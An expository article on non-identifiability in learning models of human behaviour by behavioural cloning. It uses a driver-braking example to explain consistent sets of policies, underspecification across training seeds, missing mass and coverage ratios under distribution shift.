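# Non-identifiability in learning human behaviour models: why many policies fit the same demonstrations

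## Learning a policy from recorded human behaviour

A model of human behaviour is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns what a person would do in it, or the probability of each option. Psychologists long wrote such rules by hand. A newer approach uses a learning algorithm to search for a rule that reproduces people's recorded choices. Usually, many rules can reproduce the same choices, and these rules can disagree about situations that nobody recorded. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

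As a small example, suppose a driver is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The road has twenty marks, numbered from 1 (farthest from the crossing) to 20 (nearest). At each mark the driver, still at cruising speed, either brakes or carries on. Once she brakes, the car slows to a stop and the approach ends. A camera records fifty approaches, and in all of them she carries on at marks 1 to 11 and brakes at mark 12.

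The *state* is the situation as the available inputs describe it. Here the only input is the distance, so a wet evening and a dry morning at distance 9 count as the same state. The *action* is to brake or to carry on. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. For example, π(brake | 9) is the probability of braking at distance 9. The *demonstrations* are the recorded pairs of states and actions, here 600 pairs from fifty approaches of twelve pairs each. The *support* is the set of states that the data-generating process visits with positive probability. For this driver it runs from 1 to 12, because her caution keeps the car from ever reaching 13 at speed.

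*Behavioural cloning* means fitting a policy to demonstrations by supervised learning, the technique also used to train programs to label photographs. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, divide it into four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (such as a linear formula or a neural network), choose a measure of error, and adjust the policy's parameters to minimise that error.

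Engineers usually call the person in the records "the expert", and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as assuming that the expert acts optimally. A model of human behaviour doesn't need that assumption. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives guarantees that hold for any expert policy. For example, a good model of a driver who brakes too late also brakes too late.

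### Fit, error and capacity

The usual measure of error is the average negative log-likelihood. For N recorded pairs (sₖ, aₖ) it is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ ln π(aₖ | sₖ).

The score is the average, over all pairs, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the person took. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives this as the loss in the best cloning methods of its day, and Oh and Gobet (2026) score their models of human choice by the same quantity in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. A policy that gave probability 1 to all 600 of the driver's actions would score 0, and one that gave 0.9 to each would score 0.105. Confident mistakes raise the score most. A single action to which the policy gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6 nats to the sum before averaging, and an action to which it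 gave 0 makes the score infinite.

With only two actions, the loss on one record is −[a ln p + (1 − a) ln(1 − p)], where p is the policy's probability of braking and a is 1 if the driver braked and 0 otherwise. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that minimising this loss is the same as finding the maximum-likelihood estimate of a coin's bias. Suppose a less regular driver passes distance 10 ten times and brakes there on three of them. The best p is 0.3, which gives an average loss of 0.611 nats, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. No policy that receives only the distance can achieve a lower loss on these records, because the distance is the same in all ten. The lowest achievable loss for a model of human behaviour can therefore be well above zero.

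*Training error* is the loss on the demonstrations used to fit the policy, and *held-out error* is the loss on demonstrations that the modeller set aside. Suppose the modeller fits a policy on forty approaches and tests it on the other ten. A policy that has memorised chance details of the forty will do worse on the ten, which is what a held-out test is meant to detect. But the ten approaches come from the same driver at the same crossing and also end at distance 12, so held-out error measures the fit only at distances 1 to 12.

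The *model class*, written Π, is the set of policies that a learning method can represent, and its *capacity* is how wide a range of input-output rules that set contains. Two classes for the driver differ enormously in capacity:

- The threshold class contains the policies of the form "brake at distance k and at every nearer one", for k from 1 to 20, plus the policy of never braking. That makes 21.
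- The lookup table stores a separate action for each distance, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. A small neural network can reproduce any of these tables.

How much capacity a model should have depends partly on how much data there is. Gammelli and colleagues advise using a model expressive enough to capture the expert's behaviour but not so complex that it overfits. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a case where a more flexible model did better once there was more data. In a 2015 competition, entrants received people's choice rates for 90 pairs of gambles, each pair described by eleven numbers, and had to predict the rates for held-out pairs. Models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. On a later collection of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every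 existing psychological theory.

Foster and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Assume that the person's true policy lies in Π; the opposite case is *misspecification*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded trajectories (approaches, here) and |Π| the number of policies in the class. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories that the fitted policy would produce and those that the person produces: 0 if the two distributions are the same, 2 if they never overlap. For fifty approaches and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.24 for the threshold class and 0.67 for the lookup table. More capacity costs more data, as one would expect.

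Such a guarantee does not cover what a policy would do in situations it never reaches. Two policies that both carry on until 11 and brake at 12 produce identical approaches, so the distance between them is zero even if they would act differently at distance 16.

### The consistent set and identifiability

L(π) has no term for distance 16. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives a simple solution to behavioural cloning when the lookup table stores probabilities. In each visited state, the policy uses the observed frequency of each action, and in every other state it gives all actions equal probability. The fitted driver therefore brakes half the time at distance 16. That probability is a convention for states with no data, and any other value would give the same score.

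The *consistent set* collects all the policies in the class that fit about equally well. In symbols,

C(ε) = {π ∈ Π : L(π) ≤ L* + ε},

where L* is the lowest loss that any policy in Π achieves on the demonstrations and ε is a stated tolerance. Measuring from L* instead of from zero matters for people like the less regular driver, whose best possible score is well above zero. For the regular driver and the threshold class, the consistent set has one member, k = 12. For the lookup table it contains the policy that brakes at 12 and everywhere nearer, another that brakes at 12 but would carry on at 16, and a good many more.

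The consistent set depends on the particular demonstrations, so part of its size may come from a small sample. Identifiability sets sample size aside. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace the separation to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the uncertainty that comes from finite samples from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. Let P be the distribution of the observed data and P_π the distribution that a driver following π would generate. A quantity q(π) is *identifiable* from P if

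q(π) = q(π′) for all π, π′ in Π with P_π = P_π′ = P.

In other words, q is identifiable if any two drivers in the class who would both produce exactly these data, in unlimited quantity, have the same q. The quantity can be the whole policy or one feature of it. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) uses a stricter version, in which the condition must hold for every distribution that the class can generate. It also notes that if a coarse quantity is not identifiable, no finer one is. For example, if the data don't determine whether the driver brakes at 16, they don't determine her policy.

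A reckless driver who carries on until distance 20 and brakes only there shows her choice at all twenty distances. Her data therefore identify her whole lookup table, unlike the cautious driver's.

In the framework of Basse and Bojinov, whether a policy is identifiable depends on what the data record, which possibilities the analyst admits, and which quantity the analyst wants. The driver's choice at distance 5 is identifiable under either model class, but her choice at 16 is identifiable under the threshold class and not under the lookup table. If the data also included approaches in which the pedestrian appears only when the car is already at 16, her choice there would be identifiable under the lookup table too. The threshold class did not need such data because it excluded the alternatives beforehand, and a perfect fit at distances 1 to 12 does not show whether that exclusion was right.

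When a quantity is not identifiable, the data may still narrow its possible values. Basse and Bojinov call the set of values compatible with the observed distribution the *identification region*. In their example of missing data, some people answer a yes-or-no question and others leave it blank. The observed distribution is the same whether all the missing answers are yes or all are no, so the identification region for the proportion of yeses among them is the whole interval from 0 to 1. In the driver example, braking corresponds to yes and distances 13 to 20 to the blanks, so the lookup table with probabilities can give any probability of braking at those distances.

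An assumption can shrink the region to a point. In the missing-data example, it is enough to assume that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what the answer is. The corresponding assumption for the driver is that she brakes as often at the unrecorded distances as at the recorded ones, which is 50 times in 600, or about 8 percent. This identifies a single braking rate, but the rate is only as credible as the assumption. The 8 percent figure is almost certainly wrong, because nobody expects a careful driver to keep driving toward a pedestrian eleven times out of twelve.

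If the modeller measures distance in metres, the same exact distance may never recur, so they need some assumption even inside the recorded range. The support is then the range that the data fill arbitrarily closely. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that determining a function at every point of the support, including points of probability zero, usually requires a constraint such as smoothness.

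### What the model is for

Ho and Griffiths want a human model for engineering to predict accurately in a given context and to apply in every context where the engineer will need predictions. Those contexts depend on the job.

One use of a learned policy is *predicting people*, for which the relevant states are the ones people will meet. These may look just like the recorded states. For example, the same driver at the same crossing tomorrow will mostly pass through distances 1 to 12. Researchers often also want predictions for states unlike the recorded ones. Oh and Gobet trained models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments, and tested them on new participants in familiar experiments and on experiments absent from the training data. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) adapts a language model to predict a person's behaviour in one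 task from the same person's behaviour in another, so the relevant states lie outside the task in which that person was recorded.

Another is *imitating* them. Here the fitted policy drives the car, and its actions determine which states come next. If it fails to brake at 12 even once, the car reaches 13 at speed, a state with no records. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the states seen in training and those met in use. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. It may copy a right turn at one junction and then fail at junctions the expert never visited.

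*Planning around people* requires a human model to cover the widest range of situations, because the robot needs a prediction for every action it considers. Before a delivery robot at the kerb decides whether to pull out when a car is at distance 8, 12 or 16, it must predict the driver's response to each option, including those it will reject. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) built such a planner in simulation for a robot car that had to merge in front of a human-driven one. Their learned human model took the robot's intended plan as input and returned the human's plan. They point out that the model's predictions influence the robot's behaviour, which then determines the states in which the robot queries the model. *CARE* (2026) makes the same point about more recent planners, in which the different actions a robot considers may lead to different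 human behaviour.

Recorded human behaviour often doesn't show how people respond to a robot. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) lets the human policy depend on the robot's actions in its theory, but its implementation learns that policy from pedestrian data that contains no robot actions. Robot training raises a similar difficulty. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes the common practice of using a human model in place of real people while a robot learns by trial and error. Early in training, the robot acts clumsily, so the model presumably has to produce reactions to situations that few people have ever been in.

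The first of these jobs may require only a score at distances 1 to 12, but that score may be almost useless for the delivery robot. When can we use a good fit to predict what a person would do in an unrecorded state?

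## Why a flexible model class leaves many policies standing

A good fit tells us about an unrecorded state only if something ties that state to the recorded ones. The argument is short enough to set out in premises:

1. The loss L(π) depends on a policy only through the probabilities it gives in the recorded states.
2. If the model class is flexible, every policy in it has a counterpart that gives the same probabilities in the recorded states and a different answer in some unrecorded state.
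3. So the policy and its counterpart have the same loss, and a method that compares policies by loss alone cannot choose between them.

The first premise follows from the formula for the loss, but the second depends on the model class. It holds for a lookup table, where the modeller can change one entry without changing the others, and for a neural network with enough units. It can fail for a class in which one parameter sets the answer for many states, as the threshold does for the driver.

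### Counting the policies that fit

Suppose a new camera films the same crossing, but a parked van blocks its view of marks 7 to 14. It records the driver carrying on at marks 1 to 6. It also records approaches in which a pedestrian reaches the kerb only when the car is already close, at one of marks 15 to 20, and the driver brakes at once. The records now cover twelve of the twenty states.

The records determine twelve of the lookup table's entries and leave two options for each of the other eight, so 2⁸ = 256 of its 1,048,576 deterministic policies fit perfectly. In the threshold class, k must be at least 7, because she carried on at 6, and at most 15, because she braked at 15, so nine of the 21 policies fit.

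If two smaller obstructions replace the van, the camera records marks 1 to 5, 10, 11 and 16 to 20. She carries on at 10 and brakes at 11. The records still cover twelve states, but only one threshold rule fits, k = 11. The lookup table still leaves 256 policies, because each of the eight unrecorded entries can take either action, wherever it lies.

Extra inputs make the difference larger. Suppose the modeller also records whether the road is wet, and all the data from the first camera come from dry days. The lookup table then has 40 entries, 28 of which have no data, so about 268 million policies fit. A class with one threshold for dry roads and another for wet roads leaves 9 × 21 = 189 policies. A class with a single threshold for both still leaves nine, but only because the modeller has assumed that wet roads don't affect behaviour.

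Most of the 256 policies are absurd, but the fit doesn't exclude them. One brakes at 7, carries on at 8, brakes at 9 and so on through the hidden marks. We know from our experience of drivers that nobody drives like that, but the camera footage doesn't show it. That is a good reason to use our experience when choosing a model class.

### Equal likelihood keeps the prior odds

Bayes' rule makes the role of outside knowledge explicit. For two policies π and π′ and demonstrations D,

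P(π | D) / P(π′ | D) = [P(D | π) / P(D | π′)] × [P(π) / P(π′)].

The likelihood P(D | π) is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the recorded actions, multiplied by factors for everything else, such as where the pedestrian appeared. Those other factors are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. If the two policies fit equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data leave the odds unchanged. A modeller who began by thinking "brake from 12 onwards" a thousand times as probable as the alternating rule will still think so afterwards, and more records from the same twelve marks won't reduce the disagreement with a colleague who began with the opposite odds.

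The data can still change what a modeller expects at an unrecorded state, if the prior links that state to recorded ones. A prior that gives every lookup table the same probability makes no such link. The twelve answers recorded by the first camera raise the probability of each of the 256 surviving tables from one in 1,048,576 to one in 256, but the probability of braking at mark 14 stays at one half. If the prior instead gives equal probability to each of the 21 threshold policies, the same answers raise the probability of braking at mark 14 from 14/21, or 67 percent, to 8/9, or 89 percent.

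Even a small difference in fit can strongly favour one policy over another when the dataset is large. If two policies' average losses differ by Δ nats per record over N records, the data shift the odds between them by a factor of e^(NΔ). A difference of 0.001 nats over 600 records shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.8, but over the 10.7 million choices in Psych-101 it shifts them by a factor of e^10,700. Choosing the tolerance ε in the definition of the consistent set therefore means judging how large a difference in fit matters. On a large dataset, a strict Bayesian calculation would usually imply a much smaller tolerance than the chosen ε.

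### Disagreement at a state

The size of the consistent set says little about any particular prediction. A more useful quantity is the *disagreement* at a state s, the largest gap between the predictions of two members:

d(s) = max |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs π, π′ in C(ε) and all actions a. It is 0 if every member gives the same probabilities at s. It is 1 if one member gives probability 1 to an action to which another gives 0.

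With the first camera and ε = 0, both the lookup table and the threshold class have a disagreement of 0 at the recorded marks and 1 at each of marks 7 to 14. With the second camera, disagreement falls to 0 at every mark for the threshold class but stays at 1 at the eight hidden marks for the lookup table.

Because d(s) is a worst case, a single policy that differs from the rest is enough to push it to 1. At mark 14, eight of the nine threshold policies brake, yet d(14) is still 1. An average over pairs is lower, since only 8 of the 36 pairs disagree at mark 14 and 20 at mark 10. The worst case seems right for a robot about to pull out in front of the car, but it is probably too pessimistic for predicting the average behaviour of many drivers.

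Policies can also disagree widely at a state that the records cover only rarely. Suppose the driver always does the same thing in each state, and one state supplies a fraction f of the records. If a lookup table of action probabilities is right in every other state, it stays within tolerance ε as long as it gives her action in this one a probability of at least e^(−ε/f). With ε = 0.01 and f = 1/12, that minimum is 0.89. With f = 1/1000 it is 0.00005, so a policy can be almost completely wrong in the rare state and remain in the consistent set.

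### When two policies count as different

Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the parameters but doesn't change the output for any input. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and all of them compute the same policy. Counting parameter settings would therefore greatly exaggerate the ambiguity, which is why the consistent set is a set of policies.

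Some networks choose the same actions but differ in ways that may matter. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term *Rashomon effect* for cases where many models fit equally well but differ in which variables are important. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for this effect in policies learned by behavioural cloning. In their task, a simulated taxi must carry passengers without running out of fuel. Each state has ten features, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the number of jobs done. A program computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and provided demonstrations for every state of the five-job task.

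Gross and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on these demonstrations, changing only the *random seed*, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The taxi world contains randomness, so a few test runs could not show that two policies behave identically. The researchers used a model checker, a program that calculates every state a policy can reach and the exact probability of each transition. They found that 82 of the 100 policies behaved identically and always finished five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine further groups, and every policy in those groups failed at least some of the time.

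They then ranked the ten features for each of the 82 policies by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the network's output. The rankings differed between networks, with second place going to fuel in some, for instance, and to the taxi's horizontal position in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) points to something similar in language models, where networks with the same architecture and training data, but different starting weights, can reach the same capability through different internal mechanisms.

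To test whether such differences have consequences, Gross and colleagues took five policies that behave identically at five jobs and gave them more jobs. The table shows the probability that each policy finishes every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
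| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

The five-job check could not have distinguished policy 2 from policy 3. The right actions were also spread across the five policies. Even with ten jobs, a planner that could choose any action taken by at least one of the five policies in each state could be certain to finish.

Gross and colleagues interpret the table as showing that internal differences affect behaviour when conditions change. They may be right, but they did not test whether the feature rankings predict which policy fails first. The features in this task are whole numbers, so a ranking based on very small changes measures the response to inputs that never occur. Two networks could in principle have different rankings but act identically in every possible state, and the difference would not matter for predicting behaviour. The job-count test is better evidence of ambiguity because it directly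 compares actions in new states.

### Whether training reaches policies that disagree

The argument in premises shows only that a flexible class contains policies that disagree. Training could still return nearly the same policy every time, in which case the others would matter little in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the first broad evidence against this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with about equally good held-out scores.

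They trained the same system repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran *stress tests*, evaluations on inputs chosen to differ from the training data or to reveal a particular habit. The spread between runs matters because, if the training data favoured the wrong behaviour, identically trained models should all fail in the same way. When some fail and others don't, the data did not determine which behaviour the models would learn.

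| System | Runs | Held-out result | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, a language model, matching pronouns to people | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of its gender associations with US job statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |
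| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | The same measure of gender association: 0.3 to 0.7 |

In the image results, on average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16 percent of the standard test images and to 51 percent of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Choosing the run with the best held-out score would have helped little, because that score was only weakly related to most stress-test scores.

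The medical results are more mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The variation among ten models for skin conditions seemed to depend on skin type, but only one of the four types that D'Amour and colleagues checked showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain. They also trained fifteen kidney injury models on hospital records. When they altered the recorded time of day and the selection of blood tests, the models' scores fell and varied more. Two models that differed only in random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times.

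Others had already found that the seed affects how language models do on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues repeated some of that work and showed the effect across a wider range of applications. They note that changing the seed explores only a small part of the consistent set, so the spread they measured is probably an underestimate. None of these systems models a person's choice of action, so we can only infer that the result applies to human models because the same logic holds.

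### Later replications and disputes

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts taken from real applications, did not find the same pattern. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 percent on shifted data and 2.0 percent on familiar data, excluding two datasets whose shifted scores came from small subgroups. The paper tentatively attributes this to each dataset supplying training data from several domains, along with shifted data for choosing between models. If that is right, the result fits the premises well, since fewer policies should fit broader data.

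Jordan (2023) raised a different challenge in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, after training hundreds of thousands of image classifiers. Some random seeds gave accuracy more than a percentage point higher than others on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but those seeds did no better than average on a second batch of test images. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, while Jordan estimated that true accuracy, over unlimited images of the same kind, had one of only 0.033, so most of the apparent difference between seeds on familiar data was noise from the limited test set.

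On shifted data, the runs had real differences in accuracy. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the larger photograph collection that D'Amour and colleagues also used, Jordan estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points on familiar images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. The spread on sketches was more than seven times as large, though still small in absolute terms. Jordan says the reason is unknown. Part of it may be that training constrains accuracy on familiar images, while accuracy on sketches depends on whatever each run happened to learn.

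Networks with equal accuracy can make different predictions, even on familiar images. Jordan gives the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph that 36 percent of 60,000 networks labelled correctly. The networks' stable average accuracy understates this problem for a modeller who cares about what one person does in a particular state.

Sometimes training runs split into two groups, one of which generalises much better than the other. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks to judge whether two shapes are the same. Every run started from identical weights, and only the order and batching of the training examples varied. In the two setups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on all three sets of unfamiliar images, while one or two did much worse on all three. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model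 Superiority* (2025) proposed that researchers in medical imaging include variation between random seeds when they test whether one model really beats another.

### Whether more capacity is always worse

The counting example is a reason to prefer a smaller model class when a larger class that contains it fits the records no better. Every policy in the smaller class's consistent set is then also in the larger class's, so moving to the larger class can only raise disagreement at a state or leave it the same. If the larger class does fit better, the lowest achievable loss L* falls, and policies that were within tolerance may drop out.

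Small model classes can be badly ambiguous too, if their parameters can trade off against each other without changing the fit. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. The first pair implies that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5 percent.

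Large model classes don't always produce more disagreement in practice. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so it can be treated as a policy for continuing text. For each model size, they measured how far apart the predicted probabilities were across five training runs. Early in training, the runs grew less alike even as each improved. Later, runs of the larger models became more alike again, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

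This counts against the simple claim that more capacity leads to more disagreement, but the test text resembled the training text. Models that approach the true probabilities on such text must also approach each other there, which doesn't show how they would behave on unfamiliar text. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the runs converged least on rare tokens and were further apart on them at the end of training than at the start. This would be expected if a small tolerance in average loss leaves behaviour in rare states almost unconstrained.

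Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*. In one set of experiments, they compared two ways of learning to follow an expert through a simulated maze. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the expert's move from its current position, while an *inverse dynamics model* learns to predict the move from the current position and the next one. They turned the inverse dynamics model into a policy by giving it the position the expert would go to next. They trained both on a random share of the positions in the maze and tested them on all of them, so the score included positions the learner had never seen.

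In the high-capacity comparison, both learners used the same five-layer network. The inverse dynamics model had twice as many inputs, which if anything made its model class larger, yet it was more accurate with few demonstrations, particularly in large mazes. Morin and colleagues conclude that limits on capacity cannot explain the result, and point instead to the rule each network had to learn. The inverse dynamics model can use the same simple rule everywhere in the maze, since a one-step change in position to the right means the move was "right". The expert's policy has no such rule and is close to a list of the correct turns. The researchers hypothesise that neural networks tend to learn simple rules among those that fit, so the network with the simpler target needs fewer examples.

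The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the next position already contains the expert's choice, and having to predict that position would bring back much of the original difficulty. Still, it shows that we can't rank two learners on unseen states by capacity alone, since the training method's other biases can matter more.

Morin and colleagues also tried linear classifiers, which have much lower capacity. With few demonstrations, the linear inverse dynamics model beat the five-layer one because the smaller class happened to contain the right rule. But a linear policy learned by cloning never reached perfect accuracy, even with every position in the training data, because no linear rule solves the maze.

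The driver could mislead a modeller in the same way, and the error would be harder to notice. Suppose that she also brakes at marks 7 and 8, where a side road joins, and that the second camera cannot see them. The recorded approaches that reach mark 10 would then be ones in which the pedestrian appeared after mark 8. Only one threshold rule fits every record, so the modeller has no competing threshold rule to compare it with, yet it is wrong at both marks. The lookup table still allows her true policy, along with 255 others.

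## Too few demonstrations and too narrow a range of situations

More footage from the second camera wouldn't rule out any of those 255 rivals, because they differ from the driver's true policy only at the eight marks that the camera never films. More footage can rule out other rivals. Suppose a cyclist rides beside the car in one approach out of 200, and the modeller adds the cyclist to the state description. With 50 approaches, there is about a 78 percent chance of recording no cyclist, which would leave the lookup table with no data on how the driver behaves around one. With 2,000 approaches, that chance falls to about 0.004 percent.

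With either gap, the model has no records for some states, and its predictions there depend on the training method's inductive biases. More demonstrations of the same kind will eventually remove the ambiguity caused by having too few, but even unlimited data of that kind will not remove the ambiguity caused by support that is too narrow. In the second case, the policy is non-identifiable in the strict sense.

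The modeller can't always tell from the dataset alone whether it has too few demonstrations or too narrow a range of situations. A state with a frequency of 3/n is absent from n independent draws about 5 percent of the time, so 10,000 draws without a cyclist are still compatible with a cyclist frequency of about 1 in 3,300. To conclude that a state never occurs, the modeller has to know something about how the data were collected, such as where the van was parked.

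### What unlimited data determine

Let μ(s) be the frequency of state s in the process that generates the demonstrations, and let π* be the person's true policy. As the number of demonstrations grows, the average loss of a policy π approaches its expected value,

L∞(π) = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π*(a | s) [−ln π(a | s)].

The logarithm splits into two parts:

−ln π(a | s) = −ln π*(a | s) + ln [π*(a | s) / π(a | s)].

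Averaging the first part over the person's actions gives the *entropy* of her choice, which measures how unpredictable she is in that state. Averaging the second part gives the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between her policy and the model, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. So

L∞(π) = Σₛ μ(s) Entropy(s) + Σₛ μ(s) KL(s).

The less regular driver brakes at distance 10 with probability 0.3, so the entropy of that choice is 0.611 nats. A model that assigns braking a probability of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.632 nats at that distance, and the difference of about 0.022 nats is the KL divergence.

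The entropy term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities equal the person's and positive otherwise. If the model class contains π*, the lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy term alone, and a policy reaches it only by matching the person in every state with μ(s) > 0. States with μ(s) = 0 have no weight in the loss, so the model can predict anything there without raising it.

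Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop* that in the extreme case where training and use have no states in common, even infinitely many demonstrations can't determine the expert's actions in use. But Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that cloning recovers the right policy from infinite data when the demonstrations have full support and the learner observes all the relevant variables.

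Even on the support, the fitted policy can be wrong if the class does not contain π*. Suppose a person brakes with probability 0.2 at mark 10 and 0.8 at mark 11, but every policy in the class gives the two marks the same probability. The loss is lowest at the average of 0.2 and 0.8, weighted by how often each mark appears in the records. The fitted probability is therefore 0.26 if mark 10 supplies 90 percent of the records and 0.74 if it supplies 10 percent. Unlimited data give a single answer in each case, but it is wrong at both marks and depends on where the modeller collected the records.

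### How much a finite sample misses

In n independent draws, the chance that state s never appears is (1 − μ(s))ⁿ. If it doesn't appear, its whole frequency μ(s) goes unrecorded. The expected total frequency of the unrecorded states is therefore

Σₛ μ(s)(1 − μ(s))ⁿ.

Statisticians call this total the *missing mass*, the probability that the next draw from the same process will be a state that isn't in the sample.

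For example, 10,000 draws miss a state of probability 1 in 10,000 about 37 percent of the time, and 100,000 draws miss it about 0.005 percent of the time. Every sample misses the states where μ(s) is zero, but these add nothing to the sum, so the missing mass shrinks towards zero as n grows even when the support is narrow. A small missing mass means that the sample contains most of what this process produces, but it is no evidence about marks 13 to 20.

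Rare situations can be a serious problem when there are many of them. Suppose traffic produces a million different situations, each with probability one in a million. Any one of them hardly matters, but after 100,000 draws the missing mass, which is the probability that the next situation is not in the sample, is still about 90 percent. If instead only one situation is that rare and the others are common, the missing mass can't exceed one in a million once the sample contains all the common ones.

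The modeller doesn't know μ, but can estimate the missing mass by dividing the number of states that appear exactly once in the sample by n. This *Good–Turing estimate* works because the expected number of such states is Σₛ n μ(s)(1 − μ(s))ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing that by n gives almost the same sum as before. If 300 of 10,000 draws are states that appear only once, the missing mass is probably close to 3 percent.

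*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, however uneven the state frequencies are, the expected missing mass with S possible states and n draws is at most 4S/9n. For 1,000 states and 10,000 draws, this bound is 4.4 percent. A particular sample can have more missing mass than expected, but the paper's result for individual samples implies that the excess is greater than 2.8 percentage points at most 5 percent of the time.

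These formulas assume independent draws, but the cautious driver's 600 pairs come from only fifty approaches. If the driver's mood that day affects her at every mark, the sample contains at most fifty moods, however many marks the road has. Foster and colleagues similarly note, in discussing the theory of cloning, that a longer trajectory contains more pairs but the dependence between them can keep the error from falling.

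### From training error to error in use

A state can also appear in the demonstrations but be much more common in use. Let ν(s) be its frequency in use. The *coverage ratio* is the largest value of ν(s)/μ(s) over all states,

C = maxₛ ν(s)/μ(s).

If e(s) is the model's error rate in state s, its error in use is Σₛ ν(s)e(s). Since ν(s) is never more than C μ(s), the error in use is at most C times the training error, Σₛ μ(s)e(s). With a training error of 0.1 percent and C = 50, the error in use can be as high as 5 percent.

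The error in use reaches 5 percent only in the worst case, such as when the model is always wrong in a state that makes up 0.1 percent of the training data and 5 percent of the situations in use, and always right elsewhere. If the errors are spread evenly over the states, the error in use is still 0.1 percent. The training error here is the true error over the whole process that generates the training data, not the error on one sample. A test set of 1,000 draws from that process would miss the state where the model fails about 37 percent of the time, and would then show no errors.

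If a state occurs in use but has zero probability in training, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. A model with no training error could be wrong every time that state occurs. The modeller can still bound the total error if they know how common such states are. If 2 percent of situations in use have no coverage and the ratio for the rest is at most 50, the total error is at most 7 percent, with 2 percent from the uncovered situations and 5 percent from the rest.

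Spencer and colleagues use this ratio to sort imitation problems by difficulty. They call a problem easy if the model class contains the expert's policy, because the remedy is then to collect more data. If it doesn't but the ratio is finite, they show that a learner with a simulator can correct for the shift without querying the expert again. If the ratio is infinite, the learner needs the expert's help in the new states. They found that the benchmarks then in common use were all easy, and that plain cloning solved them. They also speculated that finite ratios are fairly common in real applications. This may hold for a robot that stays close to its demonstrations, but it seems optimistic for a planner that considers pulling out in front of a car at distance 16.

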